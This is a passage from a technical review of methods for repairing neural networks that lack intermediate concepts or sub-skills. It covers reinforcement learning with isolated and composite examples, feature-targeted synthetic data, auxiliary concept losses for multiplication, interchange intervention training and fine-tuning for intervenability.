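| Identity bridge | New training run with added data | Failure | Nearly 100% with one relation; lower with more |
| Storing facts in layer order | New weights in a pretrained model | Chance | Close to chance |
| Rewarding a hidden bridge entity | New weights in a pretrained model | Chance | No success |

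The identity bridge changes only the training data, so one could also try it as fine-tuning. But Lin and colleagues trained their small models with the identity examples from the start, so their results don't show whether adding the examples later would reorganise facts that a model has already stored separately.

Retraining the upper layers is the only method in the table that changed a trained model's weights and clearly improved its two-hop answers. Zhang and colleagues prefer the looped architecture, partly because retraining adds a stage and requires extra computation. But for someone who already has the model, retraining takes less time. It took 7,750 steps and less than an hour on the researchers' hardware, compared with 1.2 million steps and 87 hours for the looped model. Retraining depended on the consistent representations of bridge entities that the model had formed during its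 original training, which took 263 hours.

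## Repair through training data: supplying the missing sub-skill

If a model fails because it lacks a sub-skill, the simplest repair is to train it on examples of that sub-skill. The developer needs no new architecture or special loss, and only has to collect examples and decide whether they should contain the sub-skill alone or as part of the composite task. Suppose a model can't name Ann's friend. An isolated example would be "Who is Ann's friend? Ben." An embedded example would be "When is the birthday of Ann's friend? Ann's friend is Ben. Ben's birthday is 3 May."

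Covering each sub-skill with isolated examples requires fewer sets of examples than covering every combination. A developer with 24 sub-skills needs 24 sets, but those sub-skills form 13,824 different three-step sequences. However, an isolated example doesn't show how to pass a result on to the next step. Earlier findings on whether learning the parts is enough are mixed. In compositional sparse parity, networks learned the composite task only when the training data also included the sub-skills. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, language models learned all the single facts but couldn't combine them without writing down the intermediate step.

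In the studies of removed sub-skills below, the language models write down their steps, so they can read the intermediate result back as text. This is easier than identifying Ben in a hidden layer, and a method that works here may not work for a model that has to answer immediately.

### When reward can strengthen a step

These studies combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several solutions to each problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes solutions like those more likely. Nobody writes the steps for the model, so it can learn only from steps it already produces at least occasionally.

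Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, expressed this condition mathematically. Suppose a step, such as identifying Ben, occurs in a share p of the model's solutions. Let Δ be the success rate of solutions with the step minus the success rate of solutions without it, and let r be the overall success rate. Among the rewarded solutions, the share that contain the step is higher than p by

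p(1 − p)Δ / r

For example, suppose a model identifies Ben in 10% of its attempts. It gets the birthday right in 80% of those attempts and in 5% of the others, so r is 12.5%. The formula gives an increase of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.75 / 0.125 = 0.54, so 64% of the rewarded solutions identify Ben, compared with 10% of all solutions. Training on the rewarded solutions therefore strengthens the step. If the model never identifies Ben, p is zero and reward can't strengthen the step. Nor can it if Δ is zero, for instance because the model can guess the date equally well without identifying him.

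### Training with one of two sub-skills

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested what happens when a model starts reinforcement learning without one of the sub-skills it needs. They invented thousands of people connected by 39 relations, such as spouse and business partner. The model had to memorise facts about some relations during fine-tuning, while the prompt supplied facts about the others. The two sub-skills were answering questions from memory and answering them from the prompt, and the composite task required both. For example, the prompt might state that Ann's friend is Ben, while the model had to remember Ben's birthday.

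Most experiments used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. The table shows its accuracy on composite questions after different kinds of training. "Familiar" questions follow a sequence of relations that appeared in the composite training data, but with different people. "New sequence" questions combine familiar relations in a new order, and "new relation" questions include a relation that no training question used.

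| Training | Familiar | New sequence | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, both sub-skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Supervised, composite only | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| Both sub-skills, then reinforcement learning on the sub-skills | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Both sub-skills, then reinforcement learning on 12,800 composites | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Supervised, sub-skills and composites mixed | 80% | 63% | 43% |

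Training on the sub-skills alone, even with reinforcement learning, left the model poor at the composite task. It also needed composite examples, but relatively few were enough once it had both sub-skills. The 12,800 composites in the fourth row are about 7% of the number in the second row, and even 50 raised accuracy significantly. This fits the distinction between latent and missing concepts.

To test whether both sub-skills were necessary, Cheng and colleagues gave the same 12,800 composites to models trained on only one sub-skill. These models did not generalise well after reinforcement learning, while the model trained on both nearly doubled its accuracy at all three levels. They also trained other models on 10% or 20% of the composite data, so that these started reinforcement learning with about the same accuracy as the model with both sub-skills. These models hardly improved. Accuracy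 on the composite task before reinforcement learning therefore poorly predicted how much a model would gain from it.

The model also had to learn the sub-skills well. When the researchers stopped the supervised training after 1,000 steps, the later reinforcement learning gave poor results. The benefit peaked at about 3,000 steps of supervised training.

On questions that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, the first error moved from 18.5% to 71.8% of the way through the reasoning. Before training, 86% of these errors involved facts from the prompt, and afterwards 70% involved facts from memory. A developer who repairs one step may therefore find that another step limits performance.

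Cheng and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the two sub-skills are a strict prerequisite for reinforcement learning to produce new composite skills. Over three training runs, starting from the sub-skills worked better than starting from composites on new relations (48.8% versus 31.5% after reinforcement learning), but there was no clear difference on new sequences (66.3% versus 67.5%). In Llama-3.2-1B, starting from the sub-skills was better on new relations (37% versus 17%) and worse on the other two levels. The last row of the table also shows that supervised training on a mixture can generalise fairly well without reinforcement learning.

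The effect of removing the memory sub-skill is also hard to interpret. The people were invented, so a model without that training may have lacked the facts themselves as well as the skill of retrieving them, and rewarding correct answers could hardly have taught it thousands of facts.

### Putting removed sub-skills back

Kong and colleagues compared isolated and embedded examples directly. Their sub-skills were 24 functions that each change a string of letters by a fixed rule. In an invented example, f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, so g(f("cat")) is "tacc", with "tac" as the intermediate result.

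The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on three-step tasks that covered all 24 functions. They then removed every task that used any of eight functions, a third of the set, from the reinforcement learning data. One condition used this reduced data. The others added the eight functions back, either as isolated one-step tasks or inside composite tasks of various lengths. The researchers tested the models on tasks of one to four steps that involved the eight functions.

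Removing the functions from the training data lowered accuracy at every task length. Adding examples that used them in combination with other functions restored much of the lost accuracy, but examples of the functions in isolation did not generalise well to longer tasks. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model has to practise a sub-skill in combination with others before it can combine it in new ways.

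A second experiment applied 300 steps of reinforcement learning to the same fine-tuned model, using either one-step or three-step tasks. Across all functions, accuracy on new four-step tasks rose from 4.8% to 14.8% with one-step training and to 42.6% with three-step training.

They found a similar result for what they call routing, the choice of which earlier results a step uses as input. For example, the third step might use only the result of the first step, or the results of both earlier steps. Removing one routing pattern from reinforcement learning lowered accuracy, and putting it back in composite tasks largely restored accuracy. Shorter tasks worked better than longer ones here, perhaps because they make it easier to tell what the pattern contributes. This finding is relevant when a model computes an intermediate result but doesn't use it.

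However, the model had seen all 24 functions before eight were removed from one stage of training. The experiment therefore shows how to restore or strengthen a sub-skill, not how to teach one from scratch.

Another experiment is closer to the case of a missing sub-skill. Kong and colleagues left four functions out of the supervised stage but included them in reinforcement learning. The table compares the resulting model with one trained on all 24 functions in both stages.

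| Test after reinforcement learning | All functions in both stages | Four absent from the supervised stage |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, seen combinations | 99% | 99% |
| Three steps, seen combinations | 98% | 96% |
| Two steps, new combinations | 67% | 52% |
| Three steps, new combinations | 55% | 36% |

If the tests used all functions equally often, roughly 31% of the two-step tasks and 42% of the three-step tasks contained at least one of the four missing functions. A model that failed all of these tasks and matched the other model on the rest would score about 47% and 32% on new combinations. The actual scores are only slightly higher, which suggests that the model may have learned little of the missing functions. Reinforcement learning on composite tasks therefore seems to be a weak way to teach a sub-skill that supervised training left out.

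### From f and g to f(g(x))

The 24 functions come from an earlier study by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. The researchers trained models on single functions, such as f and g, and withheld the composition f(g(x)). According to Qu's summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning could then teach the models the withheld composition, and the models could apply their ability to compose in new settings. This suggests that isolated examples can be enough preparation for learning a composite.

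Qu tested when this happens, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G.

Qu gave three small language models different supervised training, then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the models solved a new problem in a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

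| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 composites | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 composites | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 composites | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G separately, then 300 composites | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

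The models trained on F and G separately could carry out either operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Two of the three learned nothing from reinforcement learning, while the third, Gemma, did learn. The training logs show that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning, as the formula above would predict.

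Isolated examples of G still made the composite examples much more effective. After 100 composite examples, models already trained on F and G separately solved 5–55% of problems per attempt, while those trained only on F solved none. After 300, the rates were 19–96% and less than 1%. Part of this advantage may come from the first group's larger total amount of training.

The models that saw G only inside composites also learned it in a limited form. After 300 composites, they used G correctly in some complete solutions but succeeded at most 1% of the time when asked to apply it alone. A developer who tested only isolated problems would have concluded that these models lacked G.

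### Predicting the result before training

Qu proposes two measurements for deciding which training a model needs. One is full-solution support, the probability that at least one of K attempts at the whole problem succeeds, where K is the largest number that one can afford to test. The other is primitive coverage:

c(x) = min(q₁, q₂, …, q_m)

Here q₁ to q_m are the model's success rates on the m separate steps of problem x, with the correct input supplied for each. Coverage is the lowest of these rates, because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. If a model names the right friend 95% of the time and gives Ben's birthday correctly 40% of the time, coverage is 0.40.

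If coverage and support are both high, reinforcement learning should make successful solutions more frequent. If coverage is high but support is low, the model needs practice in combining steps. Reinforcement learning may provide that practice if some of the model's solutions succeed. Otherwise, the model needs supervised examples that combine the steps, easier problems, or rewards for partial progress. If coverage and support are both low, the model first has to learn the missing steps. Low coverage with high support suggests that the list of steps or the tests are faulty, or that the model can solve the problem without those steps.

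One can also locate the difficulty by giving the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measuring how much more often it then solves the problem. Suppose a model asked for the birthday of Ann's friend answers correctly in 5% of cases on its own and in 90% after reading "Ann's friend is Ben". The difference of 85 percentage points suggests that the model has trouble identifying Ben as the friend.

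In Qu's experiments, support predicted the outcome better than coverage. The models trained on F and 300 composites improved in all three cases, despite coverage close to zero. Only one of the three models trained on F and G separately improved, although their coverage was nearly perfect. Qu therefore doesn't claim that coverage adds predictive power beyond support. Support can mislead too, because a finite number of attempts can't distinguish an impossible solution from a rare one. Gemma, for example, scored zero on the test problems before it learned.

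This also affects Cheng and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning created new abilities. The model that had learned the sub-skills separately solved fewer problems before reinforcement learning than after it, even with 512 attempts per problem. A model trained on composites, also tested before reinforcement learning, had caught up with its later version by about 32 attempts. So reinforcement learning changed the first model more, but that model may already have been able to produce some of the new solutions with very low probability.

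### Why the studies seem to disagree

All of these studies found that knowing the sub-skills is not enough to perform the composite reliably. They differ on how much isolated practice helps, partly because they mean different things by a sub-skill. Kong and colleagues and Qu use the term for a single operation. Cheng and colleagues' isolated examples would count as composites in those studies, because answering from memory already involves chains of two to five facts. Their models therefore practised passing results from one step to the next within each sub-skill, and only had to learn to pass them between memory and prompt.

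The models also differed in what they had already seen. Kong and colleagues reintroduced functions to a model that had seen them in three-step tasks, so it had less to learn from practicing them in isolation. Qu's models had never seen G, and training on isolated examples of it first made the later composite examples much more useful.

Reinforcement learning after isolated training worked for Yuan and colleagues but mostly failed for Qu, and the difference in rewards may explain why. Qu rewarded a solution only if every intermediate string was correct, which makes a first success less likely. Another possible explanation is that Yuan's models occasionally produced a correct composition before reinforcement learning began, as Gemma did.

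It is harder to explain why the model that Kong and colleagues trained only on three-step tasks could also apply single functions well, when Qu's models could not apply G alone. The variety of tasks may be responsible. With 24 functions, each appears next to many others, which favors learning it as a separate rule, whereas a model trained on 300 examples with two operations can succeed with a single rule for the whole sequence. The timing of the tests may also matter, because Qu tested G before reinforcement learning, while Kong and colleagues saw the greatest improvement on single functions after it.

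The results suggest training the model on isolated examples until it performs the sub-skill reliably, and then on varied composite examples until it sometimes completes the whole task. Reinforcement learning can then raise the success rate. Nobody has tested this sequence on a large model with a diagnosed gap, and the right proportions of isolated and composite examples probably depend on the task.

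### Choosing examples from the model's activations

In these studies, the researchers knew which sub-skills the task required, which is rarely true of real tasks. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find gaps in a small training set by comparing it with a large reference collection of texts related to the task. An autoencoder feature counted as active in a text if its strength passed a threshold at any position. Another language model judged which features were relevant to the task.

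Let F(P) be the relevant features active in at least one reference text, and F(Q) those active in at least one training example. Feature activation coverage is then

FAC = |F(Q)| / |F(P)|

where the bars mean the number of features in a set. The missing features are those in F(P) but not in F(Q). Suppose the task is to detect harmful requests, and the reference texts activate features for robbery, threats, drug dealing and cheating in exams. If the training data activate only the first two, FAC is 50%, and the data need examples of drug dealing and cheating.

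For each missing feature, Li and colleagues had a language model write several examples from a description of the feature. They then showed the model one example that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly, and asked for more. They kept only the new examples that passed the activation threshold.

They then varied what share of the missing features the synthetic data covered. In the table, the toxicity score measures how well a model ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, with a maximum of 100. The reward score is accuracy at choosing the better of two answers. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's.

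| Missing features covered | Toxicity detection | Reward modelling | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.6 | 68.6% | 10.2% |
| 60% | 46.6 | 71.6% | 18.1% |
| 100% | 49.1 | 74.8% | 21.3% |

In toxicity detection, they also tested 90%, and performance rose with every increase in coverage. Covering more features with one example each also means using more examples, which could explain the improvement. So they repeated the toxicity test with 200 examples at every level of coverage. Performance again rose with coverage, and the extra examples at a given level made little difference.

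Choosing the missing features also worked better than choosing features at random. In a version that allowed changes throughout the model, synthetic data for random features raised the toxicity score from 39.0 to 50.6, whereas data for the missing features raised it to 62.6.

### Missing from the data, present in the model

The features in these experiments are missing from the training data, not from the model, because a sparse autoencoder can only find features that the model's activations already represent. For example, a fine-tuning set may contain no questions about Ben even though the model's activations represent him well.

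In the toxicity and reward results, the scores at 100% coverage match those Li and colleagues report for training only a final classifier on a frozen model. The hidden representations evidently stayed the same, and the classifier learned from the new examples to use information that was already there.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) described its version of the method as a way to turn concepts a model already knows into reliable behaviour. The aim was to make Qwen3-8B refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The team looked for safety-related features at layer 30 that its sample of safety training data didn't activate, then generated requests meant to activate them, along with suitable responses. Some requests were direct, and others disguised the same intent. The team kept a request only if it activated the intended feature.

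The resulting data activated 99.74% of the target features. The same number of synthetic safety examples generated without target features failed to activate a substantial share of them. The team then fine-tuned the model on 50,000 general examples plus different sets of safety examples. Accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests obeyed | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
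|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 feature-targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

A model trained on the targeted mixture, which had 8,000 safety examples, was nearly as accurate as one trained on 120,000 existing safety examples. Its accuracy improved only because it refused fewer harmless requests, but it obeyed slightly more harmful requests than it did after training on the untargeted mixture. The targeted examples seem to have helped it distinguish more finely between harmless and harmful requests.

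These methods are therefore best suited to latent concepts. To find an absent sub-skill, a developer still has to test the model on the steps of the task. A sparse autoencoder trained on another model might help, because its features could include concepts that the model under repair lacks. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B for toxicity detection, using features from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen2's own improved results by 1.6 to 5.1 points. They didn't test whether Qwen2 lacked any of those concepts, so the Llama features may just have led to better training examples.

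The method has also helped less on tasks where intermediate concepts matter most. The synthetic data raised three models' accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on school mathematics problems and by 0 to 1.5 points on programming problems. Li and colleagues suggest that multi-step reasoning depends on mechanisms spread over several layers, which features from a single layer don't capture.

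## Repair by training the hidden layers to encode the concept

Training examples specify the answers a network should give and sometimes the steps it should write down, but its hidden layers can still compute those answers in another way. A developer who knows which concept is missing can add a loss term that depends on whether a chosen hidden layer encodes it.

### The auxiliary loss

An auxiliary loss is an objective added to the ordinary one:

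L = L_task + λ · L_concept

L_task is the loss on the answers, L_concept measures how badly the chosen layer encodes the concept, and λ sets the balance between them. To compute L_concept, one attaches a small readout, called a head, to the layer's activations h. If the concept is a number with true value c, a linear head w gives

L_concept = (w · h − c)²

For a concept with several possible values, such as who Ann's friend is, the head scores each candidate, and L_concept is the standard classification loss over these candidates.

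The head works like a linear probe, except that the network is not frozen. Suppose c is 49 and the head outputs 40. Training adjusts both w and the weights that produce h, in that layer and all earlier ones, to move the output towards 49. The later layers learn only from L_task.

After training, one removes the head. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) recommends keeping the head as shallow as possible, because the main network learned less when the head was even slightly deeper. Like an overly powerful probe, a deep head can compute the concept itself, so training puts less pressure on the main network to encode it.

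The loss can also specify when the concept should appear. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) trained networks that apply the same layers in repeated passes. After pass t, linear heads had to read the value of every variable that takes at most t steps to compute. The concept can also be text, as in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), where a small decoder, used only during training, had to reproduce written reasoning steps from the hidden activations.

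### The running sum in multiplication

The clearest example of an auxiliary loss supplying an intermediate concept is four-digit multiplication, which Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied in small transformers. The concept is a running sum for each digit of the answer. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. For digit k of the answer, the running sum is

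ĉₖ = (sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous digit. The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry, rₖ. For 47 × 36 = 1692, the calculation is:

| Answer digit, from the right | New products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 2nd | 4×6 + 7×3 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
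| 3rd | 4×3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 4th | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 49 in the second row appears in neither the question nor the answer. A network that had only the written digit, 9, could not compute the third digit, which also depends on the carry of 4. With four-digit factors, the fourth digit of the answer depends on four new products and, through the carry, on six earlier ones.

### Why ordinary training stalls

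Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer from random weights on 80,800 multiplication examples. The input listed the digits of both factors from right to left, and the model had to output the product in the same order without intermediate steps. After 13 epochs, it got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and it had not improved after 60 epochs. A model with 12 layers and eight attention heads per layer did no better.

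The model quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the fourth to seventh. Once the loss on the easy digits reached zero, only errors in the middle digits remained, and further training no longer reduced them. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, a solution that small changes to the weights can't improve.

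Researchers looked for what was missing by changing one digit of a factor at a time and measuring the effect on the model's scores for each answer digit. The middle digits of a correct answer depend on many digits of both factors, but the model's scores for those digits didn't depend on the earlier factor digits as they should have.

Some models avoid this failure. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion weights reached 95% on the task before it stopped improving. The format of the numbers also matters. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained small transformers from random weights on four-digit multiplication, also without written steps. A model with 4.8 million weights got 89% of answers right with spaces between digits in the data and 1% without them. Activation patching showed that the successful models used the carry, although no loss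 had explicitly targeted it. For similar failures, simple format changes are therefore worth trying before designing a loss.

### What a successful model encodes

For comparison, Bai and colleagues trained a second two-layer model using implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the written calculation, as in 48 + 360 = 408 for 12 × 34. The researchers then removed eight tokens of this calculation per epoch until only the question and the answer remained. This model reached 100% accuracy without writing down any steps.

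Linear probes could read the running sum from its second layer much more accurately than from the same layer of the failed model. The attention patterns suggest how the model computes this sum. At positions before the answer, each first-layer attention head attends to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and the network stores information about their product there. When the model reaches an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the products needed for that digit. For the third digit from the right, for example, one of those positions holds a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and another holds a₂b₀.

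### Regression heads for the running sum

Bai and colleagues then tried to produce the same concept without the written calculations. They attached a linear regression head to the output of two attention heads in the second layer and trained each one to predict the running sum for all eight answer digits:

L_concept = average of (w_h · A_h,k − ĉₖ)² over 2 attention heads h and 8 digits k

Here A_h,k is the output of attention head h when the model predicts digit k. With this loss added, a two-layer transformer got 99% of answers right. It learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones, with the sixth from the right last. Its attention patterns resembled those of the comparison model, but one head also attended simultaneously to all the digits needed for the current answer digit.

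Bai and colleagues attribute the success to a bias towards the long-range connections that the task requires. Partial credit from the auxiliary loss is probably part of the reason. In the second row of the table above, a network that left out 7 × 3 would get a running sum of 28 instead of 49. Its answer digit would be 8 instead of 9, and the ordinary loss gives no credit for being close. The auxiliary loss is lower for 28 than for 4, the sum the network would get from the carry alone, so it rewards each product the network adds.

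Whether this counts as repair depends on when the loss was added. It was evidently there from the start of training, in a new model of the same design, because the 99% model's learning curves begin with every digit unlearned. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* gives no separate training procedure for that model, and it describes the loss as an addition to the model that had failed, which could suggest that the researchers fixed the stalled model instead.

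The experiment therefore shows how to prevent a gap, and that two layers are enough for the task, so the failed model did not lack capacity. It doesn't show that the stalled model would resume learning if the loss were added. That model already has working circuits for four of the eight digits, which might help or hinder learning the rest. To find out, researchers could continue its training with the auxiliary loss and compare the number of steps it needs with the number a new model needs.

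The running sum was also unusually easy to supervise, because the researchers knew exactly which quantity the model needed and a short program could label every example. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is specific to multiplication. For most tasks, someone has to work out the concept and then pay people, or trust another model, to label it.

### Encoding a concept that later layers ignore

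Even with perfect labels, an auxiliary loss guarantees only that the head can decode the concept, and the rest of the model may not use it. Balesni and colleagues used such a loss to train a language model to represent the bridge entity, but the model still failed to answer two-hop questions.

Networks trained without such a loss also contain readable information that has no effect on their outputs. In transformers that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the count was readable at the objects' positions in the last layers, where changing the activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although the count was hard to read there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a probe for true and false statements into features of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Removing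 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Training with an auxiliary loss could likewise produce features that the auxiliary head reads but the rest of the network does not use.

### Interchange intervention training

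Activation patching tests whether a network uses a concept. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned that test into a training objective, called interchange intervention training. It needs a causal model, which is a simple program that computes the answer through the chosen concept. For the question about Ann, the program first looks up the friend and then looks up that person's birthday. Training proceeds as follows:

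1. Choose the activations h that should hold the friend, and patch them as before: run "When is the birthday of Ann's friend?" with h from a run on a donor question about Eve's brother, Dan.
2. Make the same replacement in the causal model, setting the friend to Dan. The program returns his birthday, 9 June.
3. Adjust the network's weights so that its output moves towards 9 June.

The loss adds up the errors over many pairs of a base question b and a donor question s:

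L_swap = Σ Loss(network's output for b with h from s, program's answer for b with the concept from s)

If later layers ignored h, the network would still output 3 May, and the loss would stay high. The update changes both earlier and later layers, and weights before h receive two updates, one from each run. If the loss is zero for every pair, the network provably responds to swaps of h exactly as the program responds to swaps of the concept.

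A tiny network from the paper shows how this differs from getting the right answers. It has to say "yes" only when two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two hidden values are

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and it says "yes" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. It is right for all four possible inputs. Now suppose that h₁ should represent x₁ and h₂ should represent x₂. For the input (0, 1), h₂ is 0.5. Replacing h₁ with its value for the donor input (1, 0), which is 0.45, should make both inputs count as 1, but the total is only 0.95 and the network says "no". Over all possible swaps, it agrees with the program 81.25% of the time. One training update on a swap raised this to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

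### Swaps compared with concept heads

Geiger and colleagues compared this method with auxiliary concept losses on three tasks. In the first, each image contains four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The intermediate concepts are the identities of the four digits. During training, some digits never appeared in some positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at top right, and the test used these missing combinations. Swap accuracy in the table is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model agree.

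| Training | Accuracy on test images | Swap accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Auxiliary concept heads | 0% | 20.5% |
| Swaps within one position | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swaps within and between positions, plus concept heads | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Swapping parts of the input images | 90.9% | 92.0% |

The concept head for the top-right digit was never trained on a 1, 2 or 3, so the layer may not have encoded those digits correctly. The concept heads' failure therefore doesn't establish that the network encoded the digits but didn't use them. Swaps confined to one position failed too. The method succeeded when it could move the representation of a 1 from one position to another, such as from the bottom left to the top right, which forced the network to treat a digit the same way everywhere. The result supports making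 a concept consistent across contexts more strongly than it supports a distinction between encoding and use.

In the second task, a network had to follow commands in a grid world, and the concepts included the target's colour, its size and its distance from the agent. On new combinations involving colour, accuracy was 56% with ordinary training, 77% with concept heads and 74% with swaps. On new combinations involving size, it was 42%, 39% and 66%. Using swaps and concept heads together gave the highest accuracy on both, at 80% and 75%. Together they reached only 15% when the target lay in a new direction and 26% when the route had a new length, so supervising the right concepts did not guarantee that the network would generalise.

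The third task is the closest to repairing an existing model, because it started from BERT, a pretrained language model. The task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The intermediate concept was the relation between parts of the sentences, for example that "happily eats some stale bread" implies "eats some bread". After earlier fine-tuning, BERT had about 90% accuracy but represented this relation only partially. Fine-tuning with swaps at layer 6 or later brought both accuracy and swap accuracy close to 100%. Swaps at the earliest layers worked less well. Fine-tuning on recombined sentences also gave perfect accuracy, but swap accuracy was very low, so those models gave the right answers without encoding the intended concept at the chosen place.

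The experiment shows that limited further training can make a pretrained model use a specified concept. However, BERT's pretraining may have supplied much of what the concept required, and the experiment did not start from a model that had failed to learn the task.

Researchers need to know more to use this method than to add an auxiliary loss. As *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out, they have to supply the causal structure, which means knowing the concept, how the answer depends on it and where in the network to encode it. In the image task, encoding it in layers close to the output did not work. If the causal structure is wrong, training will push the network towards the wrong calculation.

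### Fine-tuning for intervenability

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a method for finished networks that requires labels for the concepts but no program for getting from the concepts to the answer. They had medical uses in mind. A doctor who sees that a network has overlooked fluid in the lungs should be able to correct that concept and get a better diagnosis. Their method has four steps:

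1. **Probe.** Train a probe q for the concepts on the activations z at one layer, using a small labelled dataset.
2. **Edit.** For a given input, find new activations z′ from which the probe reads the correct concepts c′, while staying close to the original activations. This means minimising λ · L_concept(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′).
3. **Measure.** Run the later layers on z′ and calculate how much the loss on the answer falls. The average fall is the network's intervenability.
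4. **Fine-tune.** Train the later layers to give the right answer from the edited activations.

For example, if an edit raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss falls from 1 bit to 0.32 bits, so the intervenability for that input is 0.68. A value near zero means correcting the concepts doesn't help.

The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The network had to predict whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the concepts were 13 other labels taken from radiologists' reports, such as fluid or a fracture. Correcting these concepts in the original network did not improve its predictions, even though the labels nearly determine whether there is an abnormality. After fine-tuning, correcting them did improve the predictions.

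The fine-tuned network also did better without any corrections. The table gives the AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). In the synthetic task, the answer depended on the input only through the concepts. A concept bottleneck model is a network that predicts the concepts first and derives its answer from them alone.

| Network | Synthetic: concepts | Synthetic: answer | X-rays: concepts | X-rays: answer |
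|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.716 | 0.686 | 0.743 | 0.789 |
| Fine-tuned with an auxiliary concept loss | 0.784 | 0.687 | 0.748 | 0.785 |
| Fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.716 | 0.695 | 0.744 | 0.808 |
| Concept bottleneck model, trained from the start | 0.837 | 0.713 | 0.744 | 0.765 |

The second row shows the effect of adding an auxiliary loss to a finished network, the experiment that is missing for multiplication. On the synthetic data, the loss made the concepts clearly more readable but did not improve the answers. Results on that task varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between runs, so the differences in the answers are too small to rank the methods. On the X-rays, where results varied by less than 0.01, fine-tuning for intervenability improved the answers and the auxiliary loss did not. Both methods used the same small labelled dataset, so extra data can't explain the difference.

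In the version that Laguna and colleagues tested, fine-tuning changes only the layers after the edit, so the concepts were no easier to read afterwards. The method can therefore repair a concept that the network encodes but doesn't use, but it can't add one that the chosen layer lacks. They describe a version that also trains the earlier layers, but leave it for future work.

The method needs relatively few labels. On the synthetic data, corrections still had an effect when the researchers used only 0.5% of the labelled set. They also tried labels made by other models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. GPT-3 generated 143 concepts, and a model that matches images with text selected the ones for each picture. Fine-tuning again made corrections more effective, although the AUROC without corrections fell from 0.879 to 0.873. The researchers lacked the resources to train a concept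 bottleneck model for comparison with the largest network, the image generator Stable Diffusion, but they could fine-tune the existing network.

An incomplete list of concepts is a further risk. In a synthetic task where the concepts did not fully determine the answer, the bottleneck model did worse than an ordinary network because information missing from the concepts could not reach its output. The ordinary network kept its advantage after fine-tuning for intervenability.

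### Fixing a concept's place during the original training

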